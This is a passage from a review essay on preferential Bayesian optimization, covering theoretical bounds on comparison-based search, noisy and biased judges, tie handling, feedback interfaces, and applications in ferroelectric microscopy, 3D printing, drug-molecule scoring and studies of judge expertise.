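This is less serious than it looks, because someone who can barely tell two results apart usually loses little by ending up with the worse one. The algorithm can also compare points that are further apart. If the peak is at 4.5, the gap between 4 and 4.5 is only 0.06, but the gap between 2 and 6 is 1, and about 10 votes are enough to show that the peak is nearer to 6. This inference depends on the hill being symmetric. On a lopsided hill, 6 could beat 2 even though the peak is to the left of 4, so comparing distant points would replace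 noise with a systematic error.

*First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) distinguishes errors in the comparison itself from randomness in the sample that the judge sees. If ten physicists vote on the same two plasma shots, the majority vote may settle which shot went better, but it doesn't settle which settings are better, because the same settings can produce a different plasma next time.

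### What theory proves about the number of comparisons

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) shows how fast any method can improve with such a judge when the utility function has a single, smoothly curved peak. The rate depends on whether the judge is still reliable when the options are close. Let n be the number of settings and T the number of comparisons.

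If the judge is right at least some fixed share of the time, for example 60%, however small the gap between the options, the remaining error can fall exponentially. No method can do better than about exp(−cT/n), where c is a constant, and Jamieson and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves roughly exp(−c√(T/n)). It picks one setting at random, repeatedly narrows the interval that contains that setting's best value, and then picks another. It repeats each comparison until the answer is clear.

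Real judges probably become less reliable as the options become more similar, with their accuracy falling towards 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two options differ only slightly in value, the chance of choosing the better one is about one half plus a quarter of the difference. For such judges, Jamieson and colleagues prove that the error cannot fall faster than in proportion to √(n/T), so halving it takes at least four times as many comparisons. Their algorithm's error falls at the same rate in T but is larger by a factor of n. The algorithm tries several points along each line to avoid comparisons that are too close to judge, since a curved function cannot be flat across all of them.

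They also show that √(n/T) is the limit for a judge who gives noisy numerical scores. A score carries more information than a choice, but close to the optimum the noise limits both in the same way. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for much more general utility functions under the Bradley–Terry model.

*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) later worked out how much repetition is needed when judges have a fixed minimum reliability. It takes a search designed for perfect comparisons and replaces each one with a majority vote. The number of votes needed per comparison grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For example, if judges are right 73% of the time, a search with 1,000 comparisons would need about 60 votes for each, instead of 10, to have a 95%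 chance of getting them all right.

These results assume a single peak. Bayesian methods allow several, and Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, prove a guarantee for one of them. Their algorithm draws a random curve from the Gaussian process and takes its highest point, then does the same with another random curve, and the judge compares the two points. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which the compared options fall short of the best one, added up over all rounds. With high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret after T rounds is at most of order

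Γ(T) × √T,

where Γ(T) is the most that T comparisons could reveal about the utility function. For very smooth functions Γ(T) grows slowly, so the average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√T. Xu and colleagues had proved the first bound of this type in 2024, but it was looser. The new one matches the bound for the same method with numerical scores.

The guarantee requires a fixed latent utility, choices that follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, errors that are independent across rounds, and a known kernel that suits the utility function. It also weakens quickly as the number of settings grows. With the kernel in Lazzaro and colleagues' experiments, Γ(T) grows as T^(d/(5+d)) for d settings, so with five or more settings the bound on total regret grows at least as fast as T and no longer implies any improvement. C-2U had about 20 meta-parameters. A search over that many settings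 may still work well, but the theorem does not show this. According to Lazzaro and colleagues, the method in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids this problem with a tighter bound, but it has to collect comparisons in batches.

In practice too, *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing methods struggle when there are many settings to adjust, because they search the whole space at once. Its method stays near the best point found so far, much as the Optometrist Algorithm did. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) shows that if only a few combinations of settings matter, the number of comparisons a random search needs can depend on the number of those combinations instead of the total number of settings. The physicists on C-2U relied on something similar when they grouped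 their settings by hand.

Comparisons can do worse than scores in a search of realistic length, even when the two have equal rates. Lazzaro and colleagues tested their method on recorded hydrogen yields for 63 catalysts made of silver, gold and zinc, using simulated preferences. Over 800 rounds, a search that received noisy yields directly had markedly lower regret than any search that received comparisons. Comparisons did better only if each measurement cost several times as much as a comparison. Even that result slightly overstates the case for comparisons, because 800 measurements would be enough to test each of the 63 catalysts a dozen times.

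The same limits apply to reward models. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the amount of data a reward model needs depends on the margins between answers and on how well the comparisons connect them. If judges compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, no number of votes will show how they would rank a poem against a program.

### When the judge cannot tell the difference

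A judge who has to choose between two equally good results can only guess, and the algorithm then treats her guess as a preference. Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, let her report a tie instead. They borrow the idea of a just-noticeable difference from the psychology of perception, and assume that the judge reports a preference only if the difference she perceives exceeds a threshold γ. If the true gap is Δ and the noise in the perceived difference has standard deviation s, then

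P(A better) = Φ((Δ − γ)/s) and P(B better) = Φ((−Δ − γ)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Ties take up the remaining probability.

With s = 1.6 and γ = 0.5, the judge calls two equal results a tie about 25% of the time. When the results differ by 1, she picks the better one 62% of the time and the worse one 17%, and otherwise calls a tie. When they differ by 3, ties fall to about 5%. A tie is therefore evidence that two results are close, and forcing the judge to guess would lose that evidence. In simulations where the judge called 10% to 20% of comparisons ties, the method clearly outperformed others that could not use ties. The simulated judges again followed the model, so the advantage with real people may be smaller.

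In this model, repetition still helps with very small gaps, because noise enters before the threshold and "A better" votes will eventually outnumber "B better" votes if A is better. A judge with a sharp threshold and no noise would report a tie every time for such gaps, so more votes from her could not separate the two results. The search would have to stop there or use a more sensitive judge.

### Pairs, lists and "I don't know"

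So far the judge has mostly compared pairs, but an interface could collect more information. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), written in 2022 but published only in October 2026, compared six interfaces. The researchers recruited 635 people online and kept data from 360 after quality checks. Half guided the summarising of news articles and half adjusted the colours of photographs, with 30 people per interface in each task. Each person worked on three articles or photographs. The first four rounds showed varied examples, and then a Bayesian optimizer chose what to show until the person was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

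The six interfaces were a slider for a single result, a choice between two results with ties allowed, a slider for each of several results, a strict ranking, a ranking with ties, and a ranking in which people could also show how far apart the results were. In the last of these, people placed results in boxes that ran from "Terrible" to "Excellent". All six had an "I don't know" option.

People who chose between pairs needed fewer rounds than people who rated one result at a time, and spent less time per result. Ranking a list took longer per round than choosing between a pair, but the two methods did not differ significantly in time per result or number of rounds. A list therefore yields more information in the same number of rounds. For example, ranking four results gives six pairwise comparisons.

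A single ranking also rules out circular preferences, which can arise when someone judges pairs and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ou and colleagues add that people's standards can shift between rounds, and that a plain ranking does not connect one round to the next. This is mainly why they prefer the ranking with distances, in which "Excellent" can serve as a common reference point. The six pairs from one ranking are not independent, though, because misplacing one result can make up to three of them wrong.

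Some "I don't know" answers in the strict ranking, which did not allow ties, were probably meant as ties. In both tasks, people ticked "I don't know" more often there than in the ranking with ties. The optimizer for the pairs and rankings discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers, so the study shows how often people want these options but not how much an algorithm could learn from them.

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances overall, and pairs where speed matters most. The evidence for ranking with distances is mixed. In the photograph task, it led to higher learned utility than pairs or plain rankings, and people rated the clarity of their feedback at about 83 out of 100, compared with 69 for pairs. In the news task, Ou and colleagues write that it also beat pairs on learned utility, but their results table shows pairs ahead. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between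 the two methods in either task.

Learned utility is also a questionable measure for comparing interfaces. In the dial example, the estimate for mark 4 rose from 0.9 to 1.5 because the algorithm had received another answer in that mark's favour, although the picture there had not changed. An interface that collects more answers per round could therefore raise the learned utility without producing better photographs. The evidence that lists provide more information per round is stronger than the evidence that they improve the final result.

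### Why more votes do not remove bias

The vote counts above assume independent errors. Asking one person the same question ten times does not produce ten independent votes, because she may remember her answer or make the same mistake again. Different people can share mistakes too. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of votes is only as reliable as about 10 independent ones. With a gap of 0.1, the majority needs about 1,080 independent votes to be 95% reliable, and a correlation of just 0.001 is enough to keep it from ever reaching that level.

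A bias that all judges share is worse, because the majority then settles on the wrong answer. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 units of utility, but B is longer, and judges treat the extra length as worth 0.8 units. They then choose as if B were better by 0.3. A single vote picks A about 43% of the time, the majority of 101 votes picks A about 7% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 votes practically never does.

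*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) proves a related result for a whole search, assuming that distortions in the judge's feedback fade over time, in proportion to t^(ρ−1) in round t. Total regret over T rounds then grows as the larger of √T and T^ρ. If ρ is one half or less, the distortions fade fast enough to do no more harm than ordinary noise. As ρ approaches 1, they hardly fade, and the average regret per round stops falling however long the search continues.

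Nobody can detect this from the choices alone, because a judge who values length for its own sake can make exactly the same choices as one for whom the longer answers really are better. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as an outcome check or a comparison in which the two answers differ only in length.

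## What have comparisons by materials scientists and chemists achieved?

Most automated materials laboratories do not ask anybody to compare results. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which each experiment returns a single number, such as a catalyst's activity, and an algorithm searches for the conditions that maximize it. Scientists turn to comparisons when they cannot write down such a number or do not trust it. They have used comparisons to look for clean signals in ferroelectric films, tune 3D printers and rank possible drugs. These searches mostly found something the judge liked, but it is harder to say whether the judge was right, because few of the teams had a measurement like the energy readings on C-2U to check against.

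### Looking for clean loops

A ferroelectric material has a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. Researchers study it by touching a microscope's fine tip to the surface, sweeping the voltage up and down, and recording the material's response, which traces a loop. A computer can easily calculate the loop's area, but a large loop may also be noisy.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026) searched thin films of lead titanate for places where the loops were both large and clean. Their method, proxy-modelled Bayesian optimization, starts with spectra from ten random locations and 20 random comparisons between them. A Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a score for each spectrum. A second model learns to predict the scores from an image of the surface around each location,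 and the search uses its predictions to pick the next location.

Each new spectrum goes through three comparisons, one with the current best and two with random earlier spectra. After 50 iterations, the search had covered 60 locations and added 150 comparisons to the original 20. Comparing every pair among 60 spectra would have taken 1,770. The algorithm recalculates all the scores after each iteration, so later comparisons can correct an early mistake.

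### A model that votes for the expert

Having an expert vote three times per iteration would slow the search, so Biswas and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to generate votes in her place. The model has no score for a spectrum that has not yet been compared, so the algorithm uses the score of the earlier sample that most resembles it. Suppose this earlier sample has a score of 1.2, the current best has 2.0, and the two random spectra have 0.5 and −0.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the earlier sample would beat them with probabilities of 31%, 67% and 83%, respectively. The new spectrum therefore loses to the current best and wins the other two comparisons.

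At regular intervals, the expert reviews all the votes the model has cast since the last check. She judges the new spectra directly, rather than spectra that resemble them, and enters the numbers of the votes she disagrees with. The algorithm reverses those votes and refits the model. Biswas and colleagues tried checks after every 15 votes and after every 30, which gave ten and five checks respectively in 50 iterations.

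The expert corrected a larger share of votes at the start, when the model had little data. That share then fell below 10% to 20% in most cases, but it spiked when unfamiliar spectra appeared. It averaged between 16% and 25% in each of the four runs, or roughly 24 to 38 of the 150 votes. If the model had guessed at random, the expert would have had to correct about half.

The borrowed score helps to explain the spikes. A new spectrum that borrows an earlier one's score can at most tie with the current best. The model therefore cannot rank a new spectrum above all the earlier ones, and the expert usually has to make that judgment. One run on the second of two data sets had many spikes, which Biswas and colleagues attribute mostly to the discovery of better spectra.

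They also conclude that the model reduced human voting by at least 75%. That figure counts only the expert's corrections, although she still inspected every vote. The number of interruptions did fall, from 50 to ten or five, which would be a real convenience at a working microscope. The correction rate may also understate the disagreement, because someone who sees a vote already filled in may accept a doubtful one. The team could test this by asking her to vote on some of the same pairs without seeing the model's choice. Still, the searches that used the model ended at locations similar to those reached when the expert cast all 150 votes herself, so delegating the votes seems to have made little difference to the results.

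### Was the chosen spectrum really better?

Voting and the numerical calculation of loop area led to different locations on the first data set and to locations close together on the second. Biswas and colleagues call the spectra chosen by voting "physically superior" because their loops were less noisy. They describe the advantage as significant on the first data set and slight on the second.

The comparison favoured the voters, because the numerical method considered only the area of the loop, while the voters wanted a large area and little noise. A method that ignores noise will tend to find noisier spectra, whether a person or a computer does the judging. Part of what the voters disliked was variation among the loops, which a computer could also calculate. A formula that rewarded area and penalised this variation would have made the comparison fairer, and it might have found the same spectra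 without any votes.

A simulated test in the same paper has a related problem. The judge compared computer-generated images of domain walls, the boundaries between regions with different polarization. A good image had a single, fairly straight wall near the centre, and a numerical score based on these criteria was supposed to validate the search. The votes led to a slightly different image from the one with the highest score. Biswas and colleagues called the vote-guided image superior because its walls were less noisy, although noise was not one of the criteria. Hardly any result could count against the method if both agreement and disagreement with the score are taken as evidence that it works.

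The people who found the chosen spectra superior also knew which method had produced each one, and they applied the same criteria that had guided the voting. Specialists from outside the team could easily compare the rival spectra in random order without knowing which method had produced them. This would show whether the team had favoured its own method, but the outsiders might share a preference for clean curves that has little to do with how good the material is.

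An independent check would measure something that had not influenced the votes. The team searched data it had already collected, so it could not repeat its best result as the physicists did on C-2U. Measuring the place on the film that gave the best result again would show how much of the advantage was luck. Testing a property that matters for the film's use, such as whether that place still switches reliably after many cycles, would be even better.

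### When random ratings do nearly as well

The method grew out of the Bayesian Optimized Active Recommender System (BOARS), in which the operator rated spectra one at a time as bad, good or very good instead of comparing them. The system combined the spectra she liked into a weighted average and searched for places whose spectra resembled this target. Once she was satisfied with the target, the search continued without her. Biswas and colleagues see this as a limitation, since something novel may turn up later, and they designed the newer method to keep the expert involved.

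On a live microscope, an operator looking for symmetrical loops rated ten spectra, and the system then chose 100 more locations by itself. This took less than an hour, compared with 15 to 24 hours for measuring all 16,384 points in the image. The saving comes from measuring fewer points, and an automatic search with a fixed target would have saved about as much. The team also tested BOARS on two samples for which it already had complete data. With the better of two models, the system predicted how closely each spectrum would resemble the target with a typical error of about 0.22 to 0.24, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. This error doesn't measure whether the target was worth searching for.

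The team also replaced the expert's ratings with random ratings of 30 spectra, which produced a target close to the average spectrum. In many parts of the film, the resulting map of good and bad places differed little from the expert's. The team inferred that the expert's target had also been close to the average, so on these samples the expert's ratings may have added little to a simple average. Ratings mattered much more when the team approved just three very unusual spectra, which produced a quite different map.

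### Vases and cones

Deneault, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Bayesian optimization improves the efficiency of printing objects with subjective qualities*, applied preferential search to 3D printing. One printer drew vase outlines, each defined by six numbers, in latex caulk. It sent photographs of three vases at a time to the phone of a team member, who ranked them with either a slender or a bulbous vase in mind. On another printer, the search adjusted six settings, including nozzle temperature, to print a pair of smooth, well-formed cones at high speed. The team ran three campaigns each for slender vases, bulbous vases and cones, with 79 rounds per vase campaign and 100 per cone campaign.

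Each trio contained the current favourite and two new designs chosen by expected improvement. This kept the favourite in the comparisons, whereas it can drop out when all the designs are chosen by expected improvement.

In two of the three cone campaigns, the search came close to the best settings within 15 rounds, or 45 prints. The third was much slower and never quite reached them. One of the slender-vase campaigns also levelled off at a worse design than the other two. Deneault and colleagues suspect that these searches spent too much time in regions the judge disliked.

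The team measured success by the judge's latent utility, which they estimated by fitting a Gaussian process to the rankings. A rising curve therefore shows that the search was approaching what the judge ranked highly. This is reasonable for the vases, because the judge's preference was the goal, and the final drawings do mostly look slender or bulbous as intended. For the cones, the team could also have scanned each print and measured how far it departed from the digital model of the two cones that the printer worked from.

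For comparison, the team ran one campaign with random settings for slender vases and one for cones. Random search did slightly worse than the guided searches for vases and much worse for cones. Deneault and colleagues warn that a single random campaign can be very lucky or unlucky. They trust their simulations of 100 campaigns per method more, and in those random search was consistently worse.

They also trained a model to imitate the judge, using photographs and rankings from some campaigns, and tested it on others. It correctly predicted 82.5% of the choices between slender vases, 87.9% between bulbous vases and 82% between cones. The model rates a new object from its photograph instead of reusing an old object's score, so in principle it could rate a new design above all earlier ones. But the team had to shrink the photographs of the cones to 128 by 128 pixels, which removed some of the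 detail that showed how smooth they were. A search that relied on this model might therefore accept cones that the judge would find too rough.

### Thirty-five chemists and 5,000 pairs

A single judge's choices can be consistent without being typical of other experts' choices. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 comparisons from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. For each comparison, a chemist imagined being at an early stage of looking for a drug and chose which of two molecules to follow up. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague to get quick, intuitive answers.

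Before the main study, the team ran two preliminary rounds to see how far the chemists agreed. Nine chemists took part in the first and 14 in the second. In each round, everybody judged the same 200 pairs, and 20 more questions repeated earlier pairs. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. When both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, so two chemists made the same choice about 70% and 66% of the time. When a chemist saw the same pair twice, kappa was 0.60 and 0.59, so chemists repeated their choice about 80% of the time. The paper's table gives higher percentages for individual chemists, but they do not match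 the kappas listed beside them. For example, it lists 92.1% next to a kappa of 0.68, but 92.1% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84 if both answers were equally common.

The chemists agreed with each other less often than with themselves, so their disagreements probably reflected different preferences as well as noise. After the first round, some chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules had obvious faults, and the team filtered out such molecules. Agreement then fell. This may be because the filter also removed easy pairs in which only one molecule was faulty, but the group of chemists had changed too.

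Disagreement among chemists limits how well any model can predict their choices. If two chemists agree 66% to 70% of the time, a model that always picked the majority's preference would match a randomly chosen chemist at most about 78% to 82% of the time.

Choung and colleagues trained a neural network called MolSkill to give each molecule a Bradley–Terry score. They tested it using AUROC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two possible answers. AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 training pairs to 0.74 with 5,000 and had not levelled off. If the score differences follow bell curves, 0.74 means about two correct predictions in three, so the model had learned a good part of what the chemists had in common, but not all of it.

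This shared preference does not simply follow from knowing chemistry. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to general language models, whose choices were often no better than guesses. The best of these models beat every human expert in the study on other chemistry questions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The chemists' shared preference could reflect valuable experience or the habits of one company.

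### Does the score predict anything measured later?

We can't tell whether chemists' preferences reflect experience or habit without knowing whether the molecules they prefer do better in the laboratory or in patients, and Choung and colleagues don't report testing this. Instead, they checked whether MolSkill could separate approved drugs from molecules that a computer had generated by combining atoms in every feasible way. It did much better than QED, a standard formula for how drug-like a molecule is. But the drugs were considerably larger than the generated molecules. When the researchers limited the comparison to smaller molecules, QED could separate the groups too. Both methods were close to guessing for very small drugs, while MolSkill did better with larger ones.

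Practical Cheminformatics' *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (2023) describes an outside test of MolSkill on 1,935 marketed drugs and three sets of about 2,000 other molecules. MolSkill correctly gave worse scores to molecules with undesirable chemical groups or implausible ring systems. However, ordinary molecules from the medicinal chemistry literature typically scored better than the marketed drugs, whereas QED scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The tester concluded that he would probably not choose MolSkill over QED, partly because he understood how QED worked.

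MolSkill's developers replied that the marketed drugs included natural products, sugars and steroids, which are unusual in the kind of project they had in mind. They added that users should first filter out molecules with known problems, since the training data contained none. After this filtering, MolSkill still separated the implausible molecules from the ordinary ones, while QED did not. This is a fair defence of MolSkill as a filter for strange molecules, but it does not show that the score can identify the best of several plausible candidates.

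Existing drugs are a weak test of the score. Chemists form their taste partly by studying successful drugs, so a score based on that taste should recognise such drugs even if it cannot predict which new compound will work. A better test would use pairs of compounds whose later results the chemists did not know, and count how often the score favours the one that proved safer or more effective. Novartis already uses MolSkill to filter compounds in several projects, which suggests that its chemists find the results sensible. But a molecule generator optimised too far for the score produced odd and invalid molecules.

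*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) came closer to checking outcomes. Chemists compared trade-offs between drug properties, while a docking model estimated how strongly each molecule would bind to its target. The search covered a library of 100,000 molecules, which included 37 known drugs for the protein EGFR and 58 for the protein DRD2. After screening 6% of the library, it had found up to 16 of the EGFR drugs and 37 of the DRD2 drugs. A random 6% would contain about two EGFR drugs and three or four DRD2 drugs. This is better evidence than a rise in learned utility, because the chemists' opinions did not determine which molecules counted as drugs. But the chemists may have favoured properties that they associated with existing drugs, and the docking model also guided the search, so it is unclear how many of the drugs were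 found because of the comparisons.

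## Does the judge need to be an expert?

The judges in fusion, materials science and chemistry were mostly specialists, so those searches cannot show whether untrained people would have guided them as well. A few experiments comparing judges with different amounts of expertise suggest that novices do well when they can see what makes a result good, or when the algorithm has measurements to rely on. Expertise seems to matter more when the important property is hard to see. But the studies are small, and the one with the clearest difference tested experts who already knew the answer.

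### Placing a molecule on a surface

In *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues asked people to place a camphor molecule on a flat copper surface so that it would bind as strongly as possible. Six numbers describe each placement, three for the molecule's position and three for its rotation.

Users adjusted one number at a time instead of choosing between pairs. The algorithm fixed the other five, and the user might, for example, turn the molecule around one axis until it looked right. In principle, one such answer is equivalent to infinitely many comparisons, because the user prefers the chosen value to every other value that number could take. In simulations with up to 20 settings, even randomly chosen questions of this kind worked better than pairwise comparisons. But they are more demanding for the user, who has to find the best value instead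 of recognising the better of two, and so is partly a proposer.

The four users were a PhD student and an experienced researcher in materials science, a non-expert, and a bot that answered at random. After 24 questions, a quantum-mechanical simulation calculated the energy of the placement the user seemed to prefer. It then let the molecule settle into the nearest stable arrangement and calculated the energy again. The second energy was the outcome check. The table shows average energies in electronvolts, and lower values mean stronger binding.

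| User | Runs | Energy as placed | Energy after settling | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 4 | −0.50 | −1.02 | 46 |
| Non-expert | 2 | −0.50 | −0.77 | 44 |
| Random bot | 4 | 0.26 | −0.78 | 87 |

Before the molecule settled, the experts' placements were no better than the non-expert's. All the people had put it rather high above the surface, because height was hard to judge by eye. But the experts had turned it so that its oxygen atom could form a strong chemical bond with the copper, while the non-expert's molecule ended up held only by weak forces. The non-expert's placements were plausible, since they settled in about half as many steps as the bot's. But they bound no more strongly than the bot's on average, and the bot's best run, at −0.96, bound more strongly than either of the non-expert's.

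We would expect this if a novice can recognise a sensible arrangement but not the feature that makes one arrangement much better than another. However, the test included only one non-expert, and Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to settle the question. Both experts also knew the best arrangement beforehand. The test therefore shows that the algorithm could recover a known answer from a person's adjustments, but not that experts would recognise a good arrangement they had never seen, which a search for new materials requires.

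### Sixty people, three tasks

Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, found much less benefit from expertise. They recruited 60 people online and assigned 20 to each of three tasks: summarising news articles, improving the colours of photographs, and reducing the number of polygons in 3D models while keeping their appearance. As in the same group's comparison of interfaces, participants ranked results that a Bayesian optimizer proposed, here four at a time, and could stop when satisfied or continue for up to 20 rounds.

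Ou and colleagues divided participants in each task into novice, intermediate and experienced groups, based on self-rated skill, work experience and how recently they had done similar work. The experienced participants were less satisfied with the final results than the novices, and this effect did not differ significantly between tasks. They also continued for significantly more rounds in the photograph task, but not in the other two. On nearly all the measures of quality, the groups did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that novices can reach an expert level.

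That conclusion is stronger than the data support, partly because the study included hardly any experts and so compared people with a little experience to people with less. Nobody in the photograph or 3D task described themselves as an expert, and nobody in the 3D task had even a year of work experience in 3D modelling. In the news task, skill mostly meant knowing English well.

The measures of quality are a more serious problem. For summaries, the researchers counted words and used BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores based on how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. For 3D models, they counted polygons and compared the simplified model's rendered appearance, wireframe and surface with the original's. For photographs, they measured how far the brightness, contrast, saturation, tint and colour temperature had moved from the original. But a photograph can change a lot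 and look worse, so similar scores here show only that novices and experienced participants changed the colours by similar amounts.

It is also unclear whether the judges had much effect on these scores. In the news task, none of the measures changed significantly from round to round, and in the photograph task only contrast and colour temperature did. If a search hardly changes a score, good and bad judges will end up with similar scores. Comparing the participants with a judge that chose at random would have shown whether their rankings mattered. Ou and colleagues consider this, but object that a random judge would also reach a good result if it continued long enough. That is true of an unlimited search, but theirs stopped after 20 rounds, and a random judge could have stopped then too.

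Experienced participants did better on one measure, how closely the surface of the simplified 3D model followed the original. Ou and colleagues had described this property as the hardest to see, so the result fits the idea that expertise matters most where quality is least visible. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the study used five measures in each of three tasks. Even if expertise made no difference, fifteen independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 54% of the time, so this finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

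The novices also had help knowing what to look for, which is part of an expert's skill. Ou and colleagues told everyone in the 3D task what makes a good simplified model, including how its wireframe should follow the curves of the original, and showed them the original for comparison. Novices still chose "I don't know" more often than experienced participants did, which suggests that they were partly aware of what they could not judge.

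### Forty novice designers

If an algorithm can measure quality directly, the person guiding the search needs less expertise. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to improve a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality, so that users could reach targets quickly without overshooting them. The virtual hand moves with the real one at close range but stretches further ahead of it as the user reaches out. The designers could change where the stretching began, how strong it was, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signalled contact.

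Half the designers moved the sliders themselves for up to an hour. The other half tested 40 designs that a Bayesian optimizer proposed, touching 36 targets with each, and then picked three from those with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy. Overshoot averaged 1.5 cm with the optimizer group's final designs and 2.2 cm with those of the designers who worked alone. Speed did not differ significantly.

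The designers who worked alone tried about 271 designs each, but they covered less of the range of possible designs than the optimizer did with its 40. Several said they had spent most of their time on fine adjustments and knew they had left many alternatives untried. The designers who worked with the optimizer reported less mental effort, but they felt much less in control and had less of a sense that the final designs were their own. Some objected that they knew what they wanted but had no way to tell the optimizer. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the results.

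The optimizer's group also had more practice, which may explain some of the difference. They touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, whereas the other group touched about 450, plus an unknown number in informal trials. Since the designers tested the final designs on themselves, the extra practice may have made them more accurate with any design. Chan and colleagues tested each person's three final designs in a separate session, so practice affected all three equally, but this didn't remove the difference in practice between the groups.

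This study does not show that novices are good judges, because the optimizer learned from measured speed and accuracy, not from the designers' preferences. The designers used their own judgment only at the end, when they chose from a short list of designs that had all measured well. Chan and colleagues add that the designers could easily observe both goals, and that other interaction techniques might give different results.

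Some designers were confused when the optimizer followed a good design with a worse one. A few thought it had broken, and one wondered whether his own poor performance was to blame. Someone who knew that Bayesian optimizers are designed to test uncertain settings would not have been surprised. Knowing the algorithm, as opposed to the subject, may help a little. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020), people answered an optimizer's queries about a function's value, often giving values far from the true ones to steer it. Those who already knew about Bayesian optimization did not score significantly higher overall than those who didn't, although they may have reached similar scores in fewer rounds.

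### How accurate does an expert have to be?

Real experts differ in many ways at once, so some researchers simulate experts whose accuracy they can set. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) combined a simulated expert's comparisons with direct measurements. The expert first answered 100 questions about which of two settings was better, without anyone testing the settings. A neural network learned the expert's beliefs from these answers and gave the search a starting point. The search then made 50 measurements.

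Each simulated expert based its answers on a distorted version of the true function, so its mistakes were systematic rather than random, like those of a person with a partly wrong theory. Huang and colleagues adjusted the distortion to create experts with accuracies from 50% to 90%. An expert who was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, made the search worse than having no expert. When the expert was right at least 60% of the time, the final result was at least as good as the standard method's, and the search usually improved faster at the start. Experts who were right 80% of the time made the search 1 to 25 times as fast, depending on the function.

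An expert who is wrong in four out of ten answers can do so little harm because the algorithm gradually stops relying on the answers. After j measurements, the weight on the expert's comparisons is

0.95^(j−1) / (0.95^(j−1) + 1),

and the rest of the weight is on the measurements. The expert's share is 50% after the first measurement and about 7% after the fiftieth. The comparisons suggest where to look, and the measurements later correct the expert's mistakes. A search guided by comparisons alone has no such correction, so it would head for the best setting of the distorted function. The 60% threshold therefore does not apply to searches without an outcome check.

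Huang and colleagues also tested eight students. Each had two minutes to memorise a plot of a function with two settings and then answered 25 questions about which of two points was higher. On average, the students were right 70% to 76.5% of the time, depending on the function, with individual scores from 52% to 88%. Their answers made the search faster. Like the materials experts, they had seen the answer beforehand, so the experiment shows that an imperfect memory of the right answer is useful but doesn't test an expert's intuition about an unsolved problem.

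In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026), the algorithm chooses at each step between an expert comparison and a measurement, based on which has the higher expected gain per unit of budget. In one simulation with six settings, a measurement used five times as much of the budget as a comparison. The algorithm spent about 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons and about 4% of the last quarter. When the expert's answers were much noisier, the share in the first quarter fell to 31%. When a measurement used less of the budget than a comparison, the algorithm used no comparisons.

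An expert's comparisons are most useful early in the search, when even a rough idea of where to look helps a lot, and least useful near the end, when the remaining options differ only slightly. But Haltia and colleagues note that their method treats an expert's wrong mental model as noise. An algorithm designed for mistakes that average out will assign increasing confidence to a mistake the expert makes consistently. Their simulated experts made only random errors, so the results do not show how much damage consistent errors would do.

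### Written knowledge instead of votes

An expert can also contribute without comparing any pairs. In *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Han, Lee and Lee (2026) used two simulations to study the design of a lithium-ion battery, one fast but incomplete and the other accurate but slow. An expert often knows which physical effects the fast simulation leaves out and when they matter, but may be unable to quantify them. The expert therefore wrote this knowledge down, and a language model used the description to compare pairs of designs. For each pair, the model picked the design whose fast-simulation result needed the larger upward correction, or abstained if the description gave no basis for choosing.

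From these comparisons, the method builds a curve that shows where the cheap simulation is likely to err most, and it then predicts

accurate result = a × cheap result + b × knowledge curve + remainder.

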